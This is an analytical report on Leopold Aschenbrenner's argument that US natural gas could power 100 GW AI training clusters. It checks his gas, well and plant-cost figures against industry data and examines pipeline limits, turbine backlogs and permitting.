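# Aschenbrenner's argument for powering US AI clusters with natural gas

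## What did Aschenbrenner claim, and why did he turn to gas?

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that electricity was probably the tightest limit on the giant computing clusters the United States would need to train artificial intelligence, and that American natural gas could remove that limit. He called even a 100-gigawatt cluster, which would use about a fifth of the country's electricity, "surprisingly doable". He saw climate commitments and slow permitting as the obstacles, and he treated removing them as a matter of national security.

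### The author and his fund

Aschenbrenner was born in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19 and joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2023. He worked there on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, citing a leak of internal information. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he disputes this and attributes the firing to a memo in which he criticized the company's security, and that OpenAI rejects his explanation. Two months after he was fired, he self-published the 165-page essay. Most of it concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, which he thought plausible by 2027. He makes the case for gas in a short passage of one chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*.

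Aschenbrenner also launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, at the same time as the essay appeared. The fund bets on listed companies likely to profit from AI, and its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. He more or less told his readers this when he ended the chapter by leaving its meaning for Nvidia's share price "as an exercise for the reader".

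The fund has since held both power and gas companies. Investment managers with at least $100 million in qualifying US-listed securities must report those holdings every quarter on Form 13F. At the end of 2024 the fund reported six holdings worth $254.8 million, and three electricity producers (Vistra, Talen and Constellation) made up about 43% of that, based on figures in Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP*. Early in 2025 it added EQT, which Fortune (2025) describes as the largest gas producer in the Marcellus, the Pennsylvania shale at the center of the essay's gas argument. HoldingsIntel's *Position history for Situational Awareness LP's holdings in EQT CORP* puts that stake at $52.9 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $133 million by the end of the year. By then the fund's largest holding was Bloom Energy, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is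 betting big on power companies*. Bloom makes fuel cells that generate electricity at a customer's site, mostly from natural gas.

The fund then came close to collapse. Its portfolio fell 67% in July 2026, according to an investor letter that Sen and Saini reported for Reuters, and it sold its listed shares, most of them to its rival Citadel. By the end of September it had bought back in on a smaller scale. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists a stake of about $11 million in Fermi, which is developing a power and data center campus in Texas. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, also reports call options on 1.4 million Bloom shares. Those shares were worth $389 million, but a 13F filing values options at the price of the underlying shares and leaves out short positions and private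 stakes, so outsiders can't tell how large the bet is.

Aschenbrenner is therefore an interested party, but he also acted consistently with his published view, backing it with investors' money and, according to his spokesperson, nearly all of his own. His losses followed a fall in AI stocks and pressure from lenders, so they have little bearing on his argument for gas.

### How bigger clusters become a power problem

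A training cluster is a large group of AI chips, usually on one site, that work together to train a model. The chips run at close to full load day and night, so a cluster needs a large, steady supply of electricity.

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used, and a large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt (GW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a constant 1 GW over the 8,760 hours in a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

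Aschenbrenner projected the growth of AI training clusters, starting from the one that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, which is about 3.2 times a year, or tenfold every two years. He measured the clusters in "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip that was then the standard for AI work.

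| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | His comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

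The power column follows from the chip column by a single assumption, 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. An H100 by itself draws 700 watts. With cooling, networking and storage the figure comes to about 1,400 watts, according to an estimate that Aschenbrenner took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. He rounded down to 1 kilowatt to allow for some improvement in efficiency. A hundred million chips at 1 kilowatt each draw 100 GW, and over a year:

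100 GW × 8,760 hours = 876 TWh

Annual US production was about 4,250 TWh, so the 100 GW cluster would take 20.6% of it. The sum is right.

The assumption that each H100-equivalent will keep drawing 1 kilowatt is more open to question. Aschenbrenner did let the price of computation fall. At the 2022 cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the last cluster in the table would cost $5 trillion, but he reduced this to about $1 trillion by assuming that chips would deliver roughly 35% more computation per dollar each year. He held power constant because he expected the remaining gains in efficiency to be limited. If an H100-equivalent needed only half a kilowatt by 2030, the same cluster would draw 50 GW instead of 100 GW. Aschenbrenner argued that developers would use the same power anyway and get more computation out of it. He may well be right, but then the 100 GW figure is a forecast of how much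 electricity developers will be willing to buy, and the number of chips does little to support it.

The table also covers only the largest single cluster. Aschenbrenner separately projected that all the AI chips in the world, including those that run finished models for customers, would use power equal to 100% of current US electricity production by about 2030. He noted that many of those chips would be abroad. Even so, enough gas for the 100 GW cluster would meet only part of the demand he expected.

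### The energy terms

Gas companies measure output in billion cubic feet per day (bcf/d). Developers plan to build a gas plant of up to 4.5 GW at Homer City, a former coal plant east of Pittsburgh, to supply a data center campus. It would burn roughly 0.75 bcf/d, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Largest Gas-Fired Power Plant in the U.S. Coming in Western Pa*. At that rate, 1 bcf/d supports about 6 GW.

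A gas plant's efficiency is the share of the energy in the gas that it turns into electricity. A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and lets the hot exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it produces more electricity from the same gas, but it takes longer to build. Aschenbrenner compared combined-cycle plants with what he called "generators", which, like simple-cycle plants, are quick to install but less efficient.

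He had in mind gas from the Marcellus/Utica, two overlapping shale formations under Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Ohio and New York. Producers there could pump more gas than they can deliver to buyers elsewhere, so the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University considers the area a likely place for AI development. A data center near the wells could use some of that extra gas.

Homer City is also an example of on-site, or behind-the-meter, power, which is generation that a developer builds beside a data center to serve it directly. A Bain consultant quoted in the trade magazine Hart Energy estimates that a 1 GW data center needs the capacity of about four gas plants. At that rate, the 100 GW cluster would need about 400, which is consistent with Aschenbrenner's "hundreds of power plants".

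Permitting, finally, covers the environmental, land, pipeline, air and grid approvals that a project needs before anyone can build or run it.

### The argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner did not number his steps, but the passage runs as follows.

1. Power is the limit that binds. The money is there, in his view, and so very nearly are the chips: he calculated that one year's output from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could already fill the trillion-dollar cluster. Spare electricity is much harder to find. US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and long contracts tie up most of the existing supply.
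2. Nuclear power would come too late. A new gigawatt-class plant takes about ten years, and on his trend the 100 GW cluster was six years away.
3. The gas exists. By his figures the Marcellus/Utica alone already produces more than the cluster would burn.
4. Companies can drill the wells and build the plants within a few years. He allowed less than a year for the wells and about two years for a combined-cycle plant.
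5. The barriers are "entirely self-made". He meant the climate commitments of the government and of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, together with permitting, utility regulation and environmental review, which in his account turn a few years' work into a decade or more.
6. The United States should therefore accept gas, or at the very least deregulate widely enough for other sources to grow quickly.

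Aschenbrenner himself qualified two of these steps. He called power "probably" the biggest constraint on supply, but a few paragraphs later he wrote that advanced packaging and memory would be the main limit on making more AI chips in the near term. The word "entirely" in the fifth step is too strong by his own account, because he had just described the supply of turbines and generators as the harder part of the plan. Changing the permitting rules would not directly fix a turbine shortage, which is a manufacturing problem.

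The conclusion also depends on a premise about security. Companies that can't get enough power in the United States could build in the Persian Gulf, where governments were already offering plenty of it. Aschenbrenner took it as given that this would be intolerable, because whoever hosts the clusters might steal or seize what they contain. Without that premise, the first five steps show only that the United States could power the 100 GW cluster with gas, not that it should.

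### Why gas, and what else he would accept

Aschenbrenner turned to gas because it was fast. He called it "the obvious, fast solution," though he said he too would prefer clean energy. He thought the industry already drilling in Pennsylvania could drill more, while reactors would take a decade and existing power plants had little power to spare. He also wondered whether technology companies would start buying aluminum smelters for their power contracts, and pointed to one that uses 930 megawatts.

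Aschenbrenner preferred gas but also accepted other sources. If the country rejected gas, he wanted enough deregulation to allow very large projects in solar power with batteries, small modular reactors and geothermal energy. In the introduction he pictured chips humming "from the shale fields of Pennsylvania to the solar farms of Nevada". His comparison of these sources is the least developed part of the passage. Solar with batteries gets one footnote, in which he said that it wasn't "a totally crazy alternative" but seemed "rougher than natural gas", and he gave no cost, land area or building time. He did work out whether gas could power the clusters, but he gave no figures for his judgment that it would do so faster than solar.

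### His own reservations

Aschenbrenner called his numbers rough calculations and said that a trillion dollars might well buy about three times as much computation as his table shows.

A larger uncertainty, which he named in a footnote, is whether a training run has to happen in one place. If developers could spread it over 100 locations, he wrote, finding the power would be "a lot easier". Each site would then need about 1 GW, the output of a single large reactor. The total demand for electricity would not change, but developers would not have to find all 100 GW in one part of Pennsylvania.

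His remaining reservation most weakens the case for the 100 GW cluster. He thought it "pretty likely" that AGI would need a cluster of only about $100 billion, or less. His table puts such a cluster at 10 GW at most, which he expected to take just a few percent of US gas production. The trillion-dollar cluster was for training and running superintelligence afterwards, or for AGI itself if it proved harder than he expected. The most urgent part of his argument is that the first AGI must be built on American soil, and that would take perhaps a tenth of the 100 GW.

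Aschenbrenner thanked Austin Vernon, who writes about energy technology, for helping with the gas estimates in private correspondence. Aschenbrenner's footnotes give the main inputs, including the daily output of a new well and the electricity that a cubic foot of gas yields, so anyone can redo the calculations.

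## Is there enough gas, and do his figures add up?

There is enough gas in the ground for the 100 GW cluster, and redoing Aschenbrenner's calculations confirms his main estimate of what the Marcellus/Utica could power. But he undercounted the wells such a cluster needs, and his figure for the drilling required to keep it supplied is about ten times too low. Neither mistake overturns his conclusion, because the region has had enough rigs in the past to do the extra drilling. A harder problem, which he did not discuss, is that the gas already has buyers and the region's output has barely grown since 2020.

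Where the figures below differ from his, the corrections come from redoing his sums with his own inputs, not from a published critique.

### From cubic feet to gigawatts

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy. A conversion table in EIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) gives a cubic foot of gas 1,029 British thermal units of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3,412 of those units, so a cubic foot holds about 0.30 kWh. Aschenbrenner put Marcellus/Utica output at 36 bcf/d, which works out as:

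36 billion cubic feet × 0.3016 kWh ÷ 24 hours = 452 GW of heat

Aschenbrenner wrote that this much gas could generate just under 150 GW with generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants. Burning the gas would release 452 GW of heat, so his figures imply efficiencies of 33% and 55%, which are reasonable for the two kinds of plant. The estimate is sound if all the gas goes to power plants.

In a footnote he used another figure, 0.13 kWh of electricity per cubic foot. That is the 2022 average for US power producers, according to EIA figures on fuel use per kilowatt-hour, and equals an efficiency of about 43%. He didn't say which efficiency he assumed for the 100 GW cluster, and it greatly affects how much gas the cluster would need. The cluster would use 2.4 billion kWh a day, so its gas needs are as follows.

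| Efficiency | Gas for 100 GW | New wells, at 0.01 bcf/d each | Replacement wells, at 20 bcf each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (combined-cycle) | 14.5 bcf/d | 1,450 | 22 a month |
| 43% (US average, 2022) | 18.5 bcf/d | 1,850 | 28 a month |
| 33% (generators) | 24.1 bcf/d | 2,410 | 37 a month |

The planned Homer City plant falls within this range. Its gas use, as reported by Marcellus Drilling News, scales up to about 17 bcf/d for 100 GW.

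### The wells

Aschenbrenner thought the 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, each producing 0.01 bcf/d. Together they would produce 12 bcf/d, which is too little at any efficiency in the table. That much gas would power an 83 GW cluster at 55% efficiency and a 50 GW cluster at 33%. The plants would have to be 66% efficient to generate 100 GW from it.

Correcting the well count has little effect on his schedule. He assumed 40 rigs would each drill three wells a month, so together they would drill 120 a month and reach 1,200 in ten months. At that rate, 1,450 wells would take a year and 2,410 would take 20 months. He allowed about two years for building combined-cycle plants, so the wells would still be ready first.

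His estimate of the drilling needed to maintain supply is much further off. A gas well's output falls as it ages, so producers have to keep drilling just to hold total output steady. Aschenbrenner assumed that each well would yield 20 bcf over its life and concluded that two new wells a month, which a single rig could drill, would maintain supply. But two wells would yield only 40 bcf, and 40 bcf a month is 1.3 bcf/d, enough for a cluster of about 9 GW. The 100 GW cluster would burn 440 bcf a month even at 55% efficiency, and so need 22 new wells a month, or a little over seven rigs. Perhaps he calculated the figure for the 10 GW cluster and applied it to the larger one.

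Seven rigs is also a long-run average, and the early years would need more. A well that kept up its initial 0.01 bcf/d would deliver its 20 bcf in five and a half years. Shale wells produce for far longer than that, but at much lower rates, and their output falls fastest at the start. If a cluster relied entirely on new wells, they would all go through that steep early decline at about the same time.

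His own inputs give a rough idea of how steep the decline is. By his count, 40 rigs were already working in the Marcellus in 2024. At three wells a month each, they would drill 1,440 wells in a year, which should add 14.4 bcf/d. Yet output in the Appalachia region grew by only 0.046 bcf/d that year, according to EIA's *U.S. natural gas production reached a new record in 2025* (2026). If the new wells performed as he assumed, output from older wells must have fallen by almost 14.4 bcf/d, or about 40% of the region's output, in a single year.

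That rate is only a guide. It is probably too high for the region as a whole, because historically low local gas prices in 2024 gave producers a reason to hold back. But a cluster's wells would all be young, and young wells decline faster than a mix of old and new ones. If output declined 40% a year, the cluster would need about 16 rigs to keep output steady with combined-cycle plants and 27 with generators. The initial drilling would take longer too, because output from the first wells would fall while crews were drilling the last. With 40 extra rigs, it would take about 15 months for combined-cycle plants and 33 months for generators.

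The claim that one rig could keep the cluster supplied is wrong, and "less than a year" is optimistic. His broader point about drilling capacity still holds. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019, by his figures, and even adding 27 to the 40 working in 2024 would bring the total to only 67.

### A few percent, and another doubling

Aschenbrenner wrote that a 10 GW cluster would use only a few percent of US gas production. It would burn between 1.4 and 2.4 billion cubic feet per day (bcf/d). The November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts US output of dry gas, meaning gas after processors have removed the liquids, at 113.0 bcf/d in 2026. The cluster would use between 1.3% and 2.1% of that, so if anything he overstated its share. The 100 GW cluster would use between 13% and 21%.

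He also argued that if production doubled again, as it had in the previous decade, the extra gas could power several of the largest clusters. His footnote starts from shale gas output of about 70 bcf/d in 2020:

70 billion cubic feet × 0.13 kWh × 365 days = 3,322 TWh a year

An extra 70 bcf/d of gas would run 3.8 clusters of 100 GW, each using 876 TWh a year, or "almost 4" as Aschenbrenner wrote. His multiplication is correct, but adding 70 bcf/d in ten years means adding 7 bcf/d every year, and production is not growing that fast. US marketed production, a slightly broader measure than dry gas, rose by 5.3 bcf/d in 2025, after the benchmark price had jumped by 60%. The EIA's September *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast growth of 4.5 bcf/d in 2026 and 4.6 bcf/d in 2027. At that pace, adding 70 bcf/d would take about 15 years.

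At the same pace, US gas production would grow by about 18 bcf/d between 2027 and 2030, roughly what one 100 GW cluster needs at average efficiency. That would supply the cluster on his schedule only if no other buyer took any of the increase.

### Why Appalachian output stayed flat

The gas resource is large enough. Gordon Feller, writing in the trade press, gives a rough estimate of over 500 trillion cubic feet for the Marcellus alone. The 100 GW cluster would burn 5.3 trillion cubic feet a year with combined-cycle plants. Even if producers could recover only a tenth of Feller's total, it would supply the cluster for nine years, provided they sold none of it to anyone else.

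Sceptics can accept all of this and still point to how slowly Appalachian production has grown in recent years. Output rose from below 2 bcf/d at the start of the 2010s to 33 bcf/d by the end of the decade, but according to RBN Energy's *Don't Stop Believin'* (2025), it then stayed between 34 and 36 bcf/d through the first half of the 2020s. In 2025 Appalachia produced 36.6 bcf/d, more than any other US region and 31% of the national total. The EIA expects it to add only about 0.6 bcf/d in 2026 and 0.3 bcf/d in 2027. More than 70% of national growth in those two years comes from the Permian, in Texas and New Mexico, and the Haynesville, in Louisiana and Texas. When US production set a record in July 2026, Appalachian output fell, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *US Gas Production Hits Record in July* (2026).

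The region's production has grown slowly mainly because it has too few pipelines. RBN Energy, an energy research firm, reports that construction of new lines out of the region had slowed to very little by 2020, largely because of regulatory and legal setbacks. Producers couldn't sell much more gas than the existing lines could carry, and the surplus held down local prices, which gave them even less reason to drill. The American Oil & Gas Reporter also says limited pipelines and low prices kept the region's growth below 1 bcf/d across 2023 and 2024 combined.

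The Mountain Valley Pipeline shows how closely gas output follows pipeline capacity. It can carry 2 bcf/d from West Virginia towards the Southeast, and federal regulators let it start operating in June 2024. With the new line open and prices higher, Appalachian output grew by 1.1 bcf/d in 2025. S&P Global also reported a ten-day fall of about 0.9 bcf/d in Northeast production, and maintenance on the line was the main cause.

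Producers have also chosen to pay down debt and return money to shareholders rather than increase production, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Will Higher NatGas Demand and New Pipes Spur More M-U Production?* (2026). New pipelines and customers therefore don't guarantee more drilling.

The shortage of long-distance pipelines weakens Aschenbrenner's argument less if clusters are built near the wells, where they would need only local lines. Such a cluster would also be the kind of customer that producers say they lack, a single buyer that wants the same amount of gas every day for years.

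The scale is more of a problem, because the cluster would need Appalachian producers to raise output by 40% to 66% unless it took gas from their existing customers. During the boom of the 2010s, those producers added about 3 bcf/d a year. At that rate, adding 14.5 bcf/d would take nearly five years, and adding 24.1 bcf/d would take nearly eight. He bases his estimate of less than a year on rigs and wells, but the region's output has never grown nearly that fast.

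### What the producers expect

Producers say they have plenty of gas and have been short of customers and pipelines. EQT expects demand for Appalachian gas to grow by 6 to 7 bcf/d over about six years, mainly because of new power plants in the region, according to RBN Energy. Expand Energy, another large producer, forecasts about 4 bcf/d of extra demand in the Northeast by 2030 and 3 bcf/d in the Southeast, and RBN thinks Appalachia would supply most of it. Some of this demand is already under contract. Fortune reported that EQT has agreed to supply Homer City and a second converted coal plant. EQT also has ten-year deals to send 1.2 bcf/d to two southeastern utilities from 2027.

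Producers have an interest in forecasting high demand. By July 2026, companies in the region increasingly expected demand to grow by 5 to 8 bcf/d by 2030, but the investment bank Tudor, Pickering, Holt & Co. was modeling growth of only 3 bcf/d, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Northeast NatGas Demand Could Grow by 10 Bcf/d in Coming Years* (2026).

Even the top of the producers' range, 8 bcf/d, would run only 55 GW of combined-cycle plants, so it could not power the 100 GW cluster if no other new gas were available. But the bank's 3 bcf/d would be enough for a 10 GW cluster, even with inefficient generators, and Aschenbrenner thought a cluster of that size would probably be enough for AGI. His case for gas is therefore strong for the 10 GW cluster, which he considered most urgent, and much weaker for the 100 GW cluster.

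### Competition from exports

Exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) are the largest new source of competition for American gas. They averaged 11.9 bcf/d in 2024. The EIA expects 17.6 bcf/d in 2026 and 19.0 bcf/d in 2027, so the country already exports more gas as LNG than the 100 GW cluster would burn in combined-cycle plants. A record 21.8 bcf flowed into export plants on one day in mid-November 2026, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *US LNG Feedgas Hits New All-Time High of 21.8 Bcf on Saturday* (2026).

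Foreign buyers are paying far more for gas than American ones. The war with Iran has cut shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and in October 2026 benchmark prices in Europe and East Asia averaged more than $28 per million British thermal units. The EIA puts the US benchmark, Henry Hub, at an average of $3.37 for 2026 and expects it to fall to $2.88 in 2027 as production outpaces demand. American buyers don't have to match foreign prices until companies build more export plants, because the existing ones can liquefy only so much gas. But export capacity is due to rise from about 14 bcf/d in late 2025 to more than 25 bcf/d in 2031, according to RBN Energy, and that increase is about three quarters of what the cluster would need at 55% efficiency.

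Expand's chief financial officer, Marcel Teunissen, told an industry conference in September 2026 that most of the new gas for Gulf Coast export plants would come from outside Appalachia, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Shale Insight* (2026). That would leave more gas for a cluster near Appalachian wells, but new pipelines could carry it elsewhere. Companies proposed 46.5 bcf/d of new pipeline capacity across the country in 2026, and Marcellus Drilling News' *2026 Pipeline Announcements That Could Move Marcellus/Utica Gas* (2026) identifies 9.42 bcf/d of it that could carry gas from the region. Many proposed pipelines never get built. Any that are built would encourage producers to drill more, but they would also let distant buyers bid for gas that a local cluster could otherwise buy cheaply.

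A developer could probably afford to outbid other gas buyers. At the 2026 Henry Hub price, fuel for the 100 GW cluster would cost about $18 billion a year with combined-cycle plants and $31 billion with generators. Teunissen predicted prices of $3.50 to $4.00 through 2030 and up to $4.50 in the five years after that, which would raise the combined-cycle figure to at most $25 billion. These sums are small compared with the cluster's cost of over $1 trillion. Buying that much gas would probably raise prices for other users, including households and factories, who would be much less able to afford the increase.

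### How much gas data centers are likely to burn

Forecasts of data centers' demand for gas vary widely, and the highest have been rising. *How AI's Power Appetite Is Opening a New Market for Natural Gas*, in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, gives a figure of up to 6 bcf/d by 2030. The Center on Global Energy Policy cites a forecast of up to 10 bcf/d by the same year and attributes the gap between estimates from Goldman Sachs and EQT to uncertainty about how much energy AI will use.

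In September 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that US data centers would use about 18 bcf/d of gas, nearly double its forecast of nine months earlier. The forecast is for 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer*. Oil & Gas Watch's *U.S. data centers could use more gas than Germany and Japan combined* (2026) puts about 15 bcf/d of that at power stations on the grid and 2.9 to 3.4 bcf/d at plants that serve data centers directly. Aschenbrenner's cluster would burn about as much as the forecast total at average efficiency, so BloombergNEF expects all US data centers together to use in 2035 roughly the gas that he expected a single cluster to need in about 2030.

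Local opposition could lower these forecasts. Kennedy (2026), in *Quantifying the AI data centre backlash, in Bcf/d*, reports that voters turned against data centers in the November 2026 midterm elections and estimates how much gas demand a wider revolt would remove. Texas had already stopped connecting new data centers to its grid while regulators audited proposed projects. In September the EIA cut its forecast of 2027 electricity sales in Texas and its neighboring states by 4.7%. The backlash counts against Aschenbrenner's demand forecast but slightly supports his claim about supply, because if fewer data centers go ahead, more gas will be left for the rest.

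## Can the plants be built in time, and is permitting what delays them?

Companies probably can't build enough gas plants for the 100 GW cluster by 2030, mainly because turbine makers have already promised other customers most of the turbines they will make before then. Permitting slows pipelines and grid connections, but faster permits would not get turbines delivered sooner. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner called the barriers "entirely self-made" but also expected turbines and generators to be "the harder part". Events since then have supported what he said about turbines.

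### What a plant costs

Aschenbrenner wrote that gas plants seemed to cost under $1,000 to build per kilowatt of capacity, so 100 GW would need about $100 billion. Construction costs have risen a lot since. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos (2026) uses $2,000 per kilowatt for a combined-cycle plant and $1,375 for a simple-cycle one. She works for Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power projects worldwide.

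A plant planned for West Texas looks more expensive still. Microsoft, the oil company Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 are behind it, and press reports put it at $7 billion for 2,500 MW:

$7 billion ÷ 2.5 million kW = $2,800 per kW

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach puts the same partnership at 5 GW. If the $7 billion covered all 5 GW, the cost would be $1,400 per kilowatt, so the higher figure is right only if the money pays for the smaller plant.

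| Estimate | Cost per kilowatt | Cost of 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | under $1,000 | about $100 billion |
| Simple-cycle, 2026 | $1,375 | $138 billion |
| Combined-cycle, 2026 | $2,000 | $200 billion |
| West Texas plant | $2,800 | $280 billion |

Every row is calculated as if the plants never stop. Turbines need maintenance, so a cluster that runs day and night needs spare capacity. If each plant were available 90% of the time, the cluster would need 111 GW of plants, and each total would rise by about a tenth.

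A combined-cycle fleet would now cost at least twice what Aschenbrenner expected, but this only slightly weakens his argument, because developers can afford expensive power if it comes quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud business can bring in $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Even at $2,800 per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt gas plant costs about three months of that revenue. A 400 MW data center that opens six months early earns an extra $2.0 to $2.4 billion, roughly twice the cost of its power plant.

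### The wait for a turbine

Aschenbrenner's two-year figure for a combined-cycle plant covers construction but not the wait for equipment. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines.

GE Vernova's customers had ordered or reserved 116 GW of gas turbines by the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Firm orders made up 53 GW, and reserved production slots made up the other 63 GW. The company shipped 3 GW in the second quarter. It expected to reach a production rate of 20 GW a year by the third quarter, and it aims for 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it meets those targets, it will make roughly 100 GW of turbines for customers worldwide from 2027 through 2030, about as much as the 100 GW cluster alone would need.

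Other buyers have already claimed most of those turbines. GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW in August, with waits of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. S&P Global reported that a Siemens Energy executive called the market "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained".

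Much of this queue formed after Aschenbrenner published his essay. Figures in ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) imply that GE Vernova had about 47 GW under contract at the start of 2025, and the company expects to have at least 130 GW by the end of 2026. It also expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher than in 2025. A developer who ordered turbines when the essay came out in June 2024 would have faced a much shorter wait.

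The pressure on turbine supply may be easing a little. GE Vernova told investors in October that new orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). But 130 GW is about five years of output even at the higher rates the company plans, so a slowdown now would do little for anyone who needs turbines by 2030.

A 10 GW cluster would need gas turbines equal to half a year of GE Vernova's current output. A rich buyer could probably get them by ordering from several manufacturers or taking over other customers' reservations.

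Manufacturers could expand faster, but they had too much capacity for much of the past decade and are wary of overbuilding again. GE Vernova is fitting about 400 new machines into its existing factories instead of opening new ones. Deregulation would not change that commercial decision, but public money might. The AI company Anthropic has proposed federal loans and loan guarantees for turbine production. GE Vernova is also in frequent talks with the Trump administration about raising output, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026).

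Meanwhile, developers are buying smaller machines, including aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from jet engines, and reciprocating engines, which have pistons like those in a truck. Martos found that planned engine capacity for US data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW. GE Vernova planned to make an extra 2 GW of an older 90 MW turbine in France. In its *2025 Investor Update* (2025), it described the turbine as less efficient but very reliable. Aschenbrenner was right that generators would be quicker, though their lower efficiency adds to the gas supply problem.

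### What developers have built and what they have proposed

Global Energy Monitor's August 2026 figures show an enormous number of plans and far less construction.

| US gas capacity | All uses | To power data centers directly |
|---|---|---|
| In development | 378 GW | 189 GW |
| Of which under construction | 52 GW | 16.9 GW |

Martos warns that it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals have a real chance. More than half of the projects for data centers have no named turbine or engine maker, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Worldwide, more than three-quarters of planned gas capacity is still at an early stage, and in six months developers pushed back the planned start of about 45 GW.

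About 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation, according to Michael Thomas of the research firm Cleanview, quoted in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*. He expects only 20% to 25% this time because so many proposals depend on uncertain data centers. At that rate, the 189 GW would yield 38 to 47 GW, less than half of what the 100 GW cluster needs. Even at 30%, the whole pipeline would add about 11 GW a year over a decade for all customers.

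The best example of gas already powering a large AI cluster is in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI built a 100,000-chip cluster there in four months in 2024, matching the size Aschenbrenner gave for that year. xAI could not get grid power soon enough, so it rented gas generators that trucks can haul, at a much higher unit cost than a large combined-cycle plant, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. SemiAnalysis later estimated the capacity of the turbines near xAI's data centers at more than 500 MW.

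xAI treated the Memphis turbines as temporary equipment that needed no air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which counted as many as 35 of them, disputed this, and the county health department issued a permit for 15 in July 2025. The dispute then spread to the company's site across the state line in Mississippi. ServerNews reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, faces a possible $6.1 million fine there over data center construction and a new legal case over turbines. Air permits brought xAI legal trouble, but they did not stop it from building faster than anyone else.

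The larger projects are at earlier stages:

- **Homer City, Pennsylvania.** GE Vernova agreed to supply seven turbines for the planned plant of up to 4.5 GW, as Marcellus Drilling News (2025) reported. The state issued a permit, and environmental groups appealed against it in December 2025, according to Marcellus Drilling News.
- **Hyperion, Louisiana.** Meta has ordered ten gas plants for this campus, which Dubach lists at 7.5 GW. State regulators approved the first three in August 2025.
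- **Portsmouth, Ohio.** In March 2026 the Energy Department announced plans for 9.2 GW of gas at this former uranium enrichment site, which the federal government owns.
- **GW Ranch, Texas.** Axios describes this 7.65 GW project, which Amazon backs, as a proposal.

Any of the last three would come close to the 10 GW that Aschenbrenner expected the largest cluster to use in 2028. He expected 1 GW for 2026. Around the end of 2025, AI companies were still racing to reach that size first, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, projected at the time that several US campuses would reach 1 GW during 2026. If even one did so on schedule, his trend has held so far. But growing from 1 GW to 10 GW by 2028 depends on plants that developers have barely begun.

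### What permitting delays, and what it doesn't

Aschenbrenner's complaint about permitting applies best to pipelines. A pipeline that crosses state borders needs federal approval and usually state water permits, and opponents can sue over both. For example, New York refused a water permit in 2020 for Northeast Supply Enhancement, which will carry Pennsylvania gas to New York, and granted one in November 2025. Marcellus Drilling News' *Pittsburgh Battery Co. & Houston Turbine Maker Team to Power AI* reports that the pipeline company Williams has since held a groundbreaking.

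Grid connections are slow too. Developers can avoid a typical wait of seven years by building on-site gas plants, according to Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading*. Regulation and years of physical upgrades to transmission lines both contribute to that wait. SemiAnalysis points out that many utilities pay no penalty for connecting a customer late, even one that has committed billions of dollars.

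Developers who generate power on site don't have to wait for a grid connection, but they still have to wait for equipment. *The Great Power Up*, a report by the law firm Foley & Lardner, says that waits for large transformers have grown from months to years, and lists skilled labor among the things developers are competing for. Faster permits would increase that competition by letting more projects start at once.

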